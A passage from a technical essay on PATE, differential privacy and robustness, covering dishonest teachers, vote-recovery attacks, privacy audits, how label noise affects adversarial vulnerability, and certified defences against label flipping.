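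Suppose an attacker alters the image slightly and 130 of the 150 teachers that voted "cat" switch to "dog". The counts become 20, 190 and 40, and the noisy vote returns "dog" more than 99% of the time. Such an attack is plausible because adversarial examples often transfer between models, and PATE's teachers learn the same task from similar data, usually with the same architecture. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it adds noise to the image instead of the vote counts.

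In ordinary use, an attacker faces only the student, a single published network that anyone can inspect and attack using its gradients. The vote noise affected some of the student's training labels but adds no randomness to its predictions. A developer could still smooth the student, but the vote noise would contribute nothing to the resulting robustness certificate.

A PATE student may still be smooth for other reasons. On Glyph, Papernot and colleagues used virtual adversarial training, which finds small changes to unlabelled inputs that alter the student's predictions and trains the student to resist them. If that student resisted adversarial examples, this training would be the obvious explanation. A fair test would compare students trained identically on noisy and noiseless votes. Nobody appears to have published that comparison, or any other direct test of PATE students against adversarial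 examples.

### Dishonest teachers

The teachers can belong to different organizations. In CaPC, a version of PATE for such collaborations, each party trains a teacher on its own data and takes part in the vote, but one of the parties could lie.

A dishonest teacher has more control than a poisoned record because it can choose its vote on every input, while the record has to influence training enough to change a teacher's vote on the right input. But the dishonest teacher still has only one vote per input, so the same margin calculation applies. In the example, 44 dishonest teachers that switched from "cat" to "dog" couldn't change a noiseless result.

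Dishonest teachers can also affect privacy by voting to turn a clear majority into a near tie, where each remaining vote has more influence on the result. In the example, moving one honest vote changes the odds by 0.4 percentage points at the original margin and by 1.4 points at a tie. The data-dependent ε would rise, but the worst-case limit would still hold if the party adding the noise is honest. On the μ scale used for DP-SGD, that limit is √2/σ per label, or 0.035 at σ = 40. For 1,000 labels it is 1.12, so someone guessing whether a record was present would be right at most 71% of the time if presence and absence were equally likely.

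Little research has examined corrupted teachers in PATE. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal note that versions of PATE assume honest teachers. They cite a 2024 master's thesis by Jiaqi Wang for the finding that corrupted teachers make attacks much stronger, and they consider PATE's robustness an open question.

### Repeated answers reveal the vote

Some services skip the student and let users query the noisy vote directly. *In Differential Privacy, There is Truth* (Wang, Schuster and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker can then recover the vote counts. The attacker submits the same input many times, records how often each label comes back, and searches for the counts that would produce those frequencies.

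The attack misplaced an average of 11% of the votes for digits and 5% for house numbers when tested on real vote counts from 250 teachers, with noise of 40 and the usual privacy budgets. With 10,000 queries per input, the error was often as low as 3%.

More noise made the attack more accurate. Without noise, the service always returns the winner, and the attacker learns nothing about the other counts. In one vote on digits, the winner had 214 votes and the runner-up 8. With noise of 40, the runner-up would beat the winner about once in 7,400 answers, too rarely for the attacker to measure well, but with noise of 100, about once in 14. In many cases, extra noise reduced both the attacker's error and the official privacy loss.

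The vote counts reveal something about the person described in the query. This doesn't break differential privacy, which protects people in the training data. Wang and colleagues trained 250 models to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000, after removing all information about education. They then guessed that a person had a PhD if fewer than 75% of the models agreed on the prediction. In a test group where half the people had PhDs, 75% of those flagged had one. Low agreement is therefore a real but weak sign of a PhD. About 1% of people in the full dataset have PhDs, and at that rate only about 3% of those flagged would have one.

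A service can store its first answer to each input and return that answer whenever the input is repeated. Wang and colleagues note that an attacker could get around this by altering the input slightly, and that a service can't store answers if it can't see the queries. Publishing a student stops outsiders from asking the teachers for repeated answers.

### Audits of private votes

In *Auditing Private Prediction*, Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues (2024) measured how much noisy votes reveal about a training record. They added one record to the private data, either ordinary or deliberately mislabelled, and tried to detect it from the answers. Each answer reveals so little that they needed about 100 million trials per query. They couldn't retrain the teachers for every trial, so for PATE and CaPC they estimated how the votes vary and simulated them.

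The four systems they audited differ in how reliably one record controls a vote:

- PATE assigns records to teachers at random, so a given record has a less predictable effect.
- CaPC keeps each party's data fixed, which makes it easier to flip a particular vote.
- PromptPATE uses a language model as every teacher and puts one private example in each prompt. Changing that example can flip the vote almost at will.
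- Private-kNN treats each record as a teacher and takes a vote among those most similar to the query.

Among the first three, PATE leaked least and PromptPATE most. When the attacker could repeat a chosen query, PromptPATE leaked close to the maximum possible for its votes. A record's control over a vote, which makes a system easy to poison, therefore also makes the record easier to detect.

Ordinary queries revealed much less. For PATE, Chadha and colleagues found negligible leakage when the attacker planted a mislabelled record but could see answers only to normal test images. This is the case that matters for a student, because its training labels come from such queries and it can't leak more than those labels do. The result may partly reflect a weak attack, since the records Chadha and colleagues designed to change a teacher's vote on many images at once worked no better than simple mislabelled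 ones.

The audits also found that the data-dependent limit from the 2018 analysis was loose. For a given set of votes, one can calculate exactly how much moving one vote changes the probability of each label, and the leakage calculated this way was clearly below the limit. PATE's published ε values may therefore overstate the real privacy loss. Turning that calculation into a better guarantee would require checking every possible pair of neighbouring vote counts, which Chadha and colleagues consider computationally infeasible with their current method.

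## What do noisy labels do to the model trained on them?

A PATE student learns from noisy votes, so some of its training labels are wrong. Developers who randomize labels to keep them private also train on some wrong ones. Wrong labels that stay the same throughout training can make a model easier to fool, while labels that flip at random from one step to the next can steer training towards simpler solutions.

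### Why fitting wrong labels creates adversarial examples

A large neural network can fit every label in its training set, including the wrong ones. If a picture of a cat is labeled "dog", a model that fits this label will classify that picture as a dog, and usually very similar pictures too. If an attacker can alter another cat picture so that it falls within this small region of error, the altered picture is an adversarial example.

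Suppose 1% of labels are wrong at random, and 0.1% of the data lies among the inputs an attacker can reach from a given picture. The chance that at least one training example within reach has a wrong label grows with the size of the training set.

| Training examples | Expected wrong labels nearby | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

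In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) proved a formal version of this idea. They assume that every input has some chance of a wrong label, and that the model fits all its training labels yet approaches the best possible classifier as the data grow. With enough data, there is then an error within any chosen distance of every input. These errors take up a share of the input space that shrinks toward zero, so test accuracy doesn't reveal them. Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, compares them to raisins in bread, which are everywhere but fill little of the loaf. Random noise added to an input therefore rarely causes one of these errors, but an attacker can find one by searching.

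Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, worked out how much data is enough. Their theorem covers two classes and flips each training label independently with probability η. Choose any closed and bounded region C of inputs, and let μ(C) be the share of the data it holds. Let ρ be the size of the attack and N the number of balls of radius ρ/2 needed to cover C. If the number of training examples m satisfies

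m ≥ (8N/(μ(C)·η)) · log(2N/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all m labels has an adversarial risk of at least μ(C)/4. Adversarial risk is the share of inputs that an attacker can get misclassified with a change of size at most ρ. The theorem assumes nothing about the type of model or how it was trained. The proof finds balls that hold a lot of data and shows that each is likely to contain a wrong label. Any two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart, so the attacker can reach that label from anywhere in the ball.

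However, N grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. For handwritten digits and ρ = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem needs about 10⁷⁸⁴ images. Dividing the space into cubes of side 0.2 gives about 10⁵⁴⁸ instead, but no dataset could be that large either. They also prove that no theorem this general can hold with far fewer examples. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy labels in d dimensions and stay robust. For d = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, that is about 19 trillion labels.

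Yet earlier experiments found that label noise made real networks much easier to fool when they were trained on only 50,000 digits. The theorem can't explain this, so the cause must lie in the data or in the kinds of function that networks learn. Paleka and Sanyal illustrate one possible explanation with data that all lie on a line. Around each mislabelled point, a classifier can make errors on only a tiny stretch of the line but across a much wider region just above it, like the top of a T. Ordinary inputs stay on the line and almost never fall in the error region, but an attacker can reach it by nudging an input upwards.

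### Models and labels that escape the argument

The argument applies only to models that fit the wrong labels in their training data. As Belkin notes, people rarely train neural networks to a perfect fit. They usually stop when the loss on held-out data stops falling, so the model may never fit many of the wrong labels.

Training privately on the labels also limits how well a model can fit wrong ones. If ε is small, a single wrong label can't greatly raise the chance that the model misclassifies its image, so DP-SGD can't fit most isolated wrong labels. At ε = 8, this limit is too loose to be useful. A PATE student can fit every label it receives, even when ε is small, because the noise protects the private records before the student sees the labels.

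The pattern of the errors also matters. Paleka and Sanyal trained ResNet-34 networks to fit every label in a version of CIFAR-10 relabelled by people, who got about 9% of the labels wrong. Under PGD attacks, the network trained on these labels was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels. Uniformly random errors at the same rate did more harm than human errors, both here and on CIFAR-100, where about 40% of the labels were wrong. People tended to mislabel unusual pictures, which have few others near them, so the region the network misclassifies around such a picture puts few inputs at risk.

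Uniform label noise is close to the worst case for adversarial risk. Paleka and Sanyal compared it with poisoning, in which an attacker places the same proportion of wrong labels wherever they do the most damage. Uniform noise causes at least half as much adversarial risk as poisoning if the training set is larger by a logarithmic factor and the test-time perturbations can be twice as large.

### How far the theorem reaches a PATE student

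PATE's errors are concentrated on inputs where the teachers disagree. With enough teachers, the noise almost never overturns a unanimous vote, but it flips almost half of near ties. Suppose the teachers agree completely on 900 public inputs and split almost evenly on another 100. The student gets about 50 labels that differ from the teachers' majority, practically all of them among the 100 contested inputs. If the theorem's argument works here, it works only in the contested region. With 10% of the data in that region, the adversarial risk it guarantees would be at most 2.5%. Many of those inputs are also close to a true class boundary, where a small change to the input can change even a perfect classifier's label.

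A student also has few labels. In Mühl and colleagues' tests at ε = 1, only about 11 were wrong for digits and 32 for house numbers. A neighbourhood with 0.1% of the data would contain a wrong label about 1% of the time for digits and 3% for house numbers. These figures may understate the risk, because students often learn from unlabelled images too, and a wrong label can spread to similar images during training. Teachers can also agree on a wrong answer, which is an error unrelated to the noise.

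Tran and colleagues suggest softening the effect of close votes by giving the student each label's noisy share of the vote instead of the winning label. The student can then learn from a 51–49 split that the input is ambiguous, whereas a hard label would teach it one answer with full confidence. In their tests, this made the student's weights less sensitive to the noise without reducing accuracy. The worst-case privacy loss is the same, but the developer can no longer count a lower loss when the teachers agree strongly, because that reduction depends on releasing only the winning label.

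Tran and colleagues also cite earlier work on defensive distillation, in which soft labels made classifiers more robust to adversarial examples. This is weak support, because Carlini and Wagner later broke that defence.

### Fresh noise at every step

A network can't memorize a wrong label that keeps changing. If an image's label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong in each epoch, the image has the right label in about 90 of 100 epochs, whereas an image with a fixed wrong label never has the right one.

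Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, studied networks that predict a number, with fresh noise of +σ or −σ on each label. Ordinary SGD stops once the model fits every example, because all the gradients are zero. Label noise keeps the weights moving, and it moves them most where the model's output is most sensitive to them. Training then behaves roughly as if it were minimizing

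L(θ) + (ησ²/B) · R(θ),

where L is the training loss, η the learning rate and B the batch size. For small learning rates, R is a quarter of the trace of the Hessian, the measure of total curvature that weight noise also penalizes. The proof assumes a smooth model that starts close to a perfect fit.

For example, a network that predicts y as uvx fits the single data point x = 1, y = 2 when u = 4 and v = 0.5. If label noise then creates an error r, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error changes u by −ηrv and v by −ηru, which multiplies u² − v² by 1 − η²r². With a learning rate of η = 0.01 and label noise of standard deviation σ = 1, this difference shrinks by about 0.01% per step and halves in under 7,000 steps. The weights drift towards u = v = √2, the flattest solution. The network still computes roughly 2x throughout, so the drift makes it almost no easier or harder to attack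 by changing x.

In other networks, label noise does change the learned function. Damian and colleagues cite a proof that label noise leads diagonal linear networks to the true sparse solution. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) finds that with the Adam optimizer, the implicit penalty from label noise is closer to one that directly favours sparsity. Sparsity helps against some attacks but not others.

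SGD's preference for flat minima also depends on how the label noise is spread across outputs. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) solves a model of linear networks with several outputs. In this model, SGD moves toward the solution where gradients fluctuate least, which is the flattest one only if all outputs have equal and independent label noise. Suppose a two-layer network is trained to copy two independent inputs of equal variance to two outputs. If the noise on one output has ten times the standard deviation of the noise on the other, the paper's formula gives a solution 2.3 times as sharp as the flattest. Networks with nonlinear layers, including transformers, also reached sharper solutions as the noise became more uneven. Votes in PATE are likely to produce uneven noise because teachers confuse some classes more than others.

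Label noise that is redrawn at each training step can improve test accuracy. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and flipped 5%, 10% or 20% of the labels at each step. Test accuracy rose by about 1.5%. The networks trained with noise also kept more of their accuracy when a given share of their weights was removed, which suggests that their solutions were sparser. The baseline used no weight decay or momentum, so the gain over a well-tuned network may be smaller.

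Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization in the Low SNR Regime?*, explain how random label flips can prevent memorization. Their inputs have a signal patch and a random patch, like those of Shi and colleagues. They prove that when the signal is weak, ordinary gradient descent fits the training data by memorizing the random patches and still gets at least 24% of new examples wrong. With fresh label flips, the error on new examples is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²), where d is the length of a patch, n is the number of training examples and C is a constant. This bound is small only when d is much larger than n².

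Label flips limit memorization because a confident model reacts strongly to a wrong label. Suppose labels flip 10% of the time and the model gives an example's true label a probability of 99%. Under the logistic loss, a correct label pushes the output up with strength 0.01, and a flipped one pushes it down with strength 0.99. Weighted by how often each occurs, the downward push is 11 times as strong. The two balance at 90% confidence, so the model can't keep memorizing an example's random patch. The model still learns the signal because all the examples share it, and the effect of the flips on it largely averages out.

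In a simulation by Huang and colleagues with 200 examples, patches of length 2,000 and a flip rate of 10%, ordinary gradient descent reduced the training loss almost to zero, but the model did poorly on new examples. With label noise, the training loss stayed around 0.5 while test accuracy steadily improved. They did not measure accuracy under attack. Less memorization might leave an attacker with fewer accidental patterns to exploit, but only a test with adversarial examples could confirm that.

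### Randomizing labels for privacy

Sometimes only the labels are sensitive. For example, an advertiser may already know which pages people visited but not what they bought. Label differential privacy covers this case by defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ in one label.

Randomized response is the simplest way to achieve it. With two labels, each person reports the true label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and the other one with probability

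q = 1/(1 + e^ε).

Any reported label is then at most (1 − q)/q = e^ε times as likely under one true label as under the other, which satisfies the definition with δ = 0. With k labels, the person reports the true one with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and otherwise picks one of the others at random.

| ε | Wrong labels, 2 classes | Wrong labels, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 85% |
| 1 | 27% | 77% |
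| 2 | 12% | 55% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.03% | 0.3% |

The person draws the random label once, and the developer can then train on it for as long as they like without further privacy loss. Drawing a new random label in every epoch would protect the person much less, because at ε = 1, someone who saw 100 independent versions of a label could take the majority and be wrong less than once in a million times. Fixed noise therefore hides labels much better, but the model can memorize the noisy labels, which fresh noise discourages.

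Randomized response with two labels produces the uniform errors that Paleka and Sanyal assume. At ε = 2, about 12% of labels are wrong, so a neighbourhood containing 10 of 10,000 training examples would include a wrong label about 70% of the time, compared with 10% if only 1% of labels were wrong. A model that reaches 100% accuracy on these noisy labels has fitted the errors. Because the developer knows the error rate, they can stop training earlier or correct the loss for it.

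### Certifying against flipped labels

An attacker may also flip training labels, for instance by marking spam emails as harmless. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) defends against this by flipping more labels at random. In principle, the method flips each training label with probability q, trains a classifier, records its answer for a test input, and repeats. The final answer is the majority vote over all possible random flips.

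Suppose the noise flips each label with probability q = 0.1 and the winning answer has 99% of the vote. If the attacker flips one label, any outcome becomes at most 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as likely, so the losing answer's share rises from 1% to at most 9%. Two flips could be enough to change the result. In the worst case, the classifier gives the losing answer exactly when two particular labels both end up flipped. That happens 1% of the time on clean data but 81% of the time after the attacker has flipped both.

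For larger numbers of flips, Rosenfeld and colleagues give a simple formula. If the winner has a share p of the vote, the answer is safe against r flipped labels as long as

r ≤ ln(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) · ln(q/(1 − q))).

At p = 0.99, the formula certifies robustness to 4 label flips for q = 0.3 and 19 for q = 0.4. The formula is not tight, so it certifies none for q = 0.1 even though one flip is safe. An exact calculation certifies about twice as many flips but takes longer. More noise increases the number of certified flips only if the vote stays one-sided, and training on noisier labels usually makes the vote closer.

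Training thousands of networks on different random labels would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use least-squares classifiers on fixed features. The output for a test input is a weighted sum of the training labels, and they can bound the effect of random flips on that sum without sampling or retraining. The certificate therefore holds with certainty, whereas certificates for smoothed neural networks have a small chance of being wrong.

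They tested the method on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. An attacker who could flip up to 23 training labels for each test image could fool an undefended classifier on more than 99% of the test images. With q = 0.0001, the smoothed classifier was certifiably correct on 81.3% of test images against the same number of flips. By the simple formula, such a certificate requires the losing label's share of the vote to be below 10⁻¹⁸⁴. No amount of sampling could establish a share that small, and the exact method needed high-precision arithmetic.

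On CIFAR-10 with q = 0.12, half of the test images were classified correctly and certified against up to 175 flipped labels out of 50,000. Levine and Feizi's voting method, which adds no noise, certified against more than twice as many flips. Both methods depend on features that the attacker's labels can't affect. Rosenfeld and colleagues learned the CIFAR-10 features without labels, and for Dogfish they used a network trained on ImageNet with the dogs and fish removed. The certificates don't cover changes to the test image.

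The certified classifier isn't label-private, even though it uses the same kind of flips as randomized response. It averages over all possible flips, so its output is a fixed function of the true labels, with no randomness to hide them. A developer who wants label privacy has to draw the flips once and train on the result. Group privacy then gives weaker protection than the certified classifier does against an attacker who changes some of the true labels.
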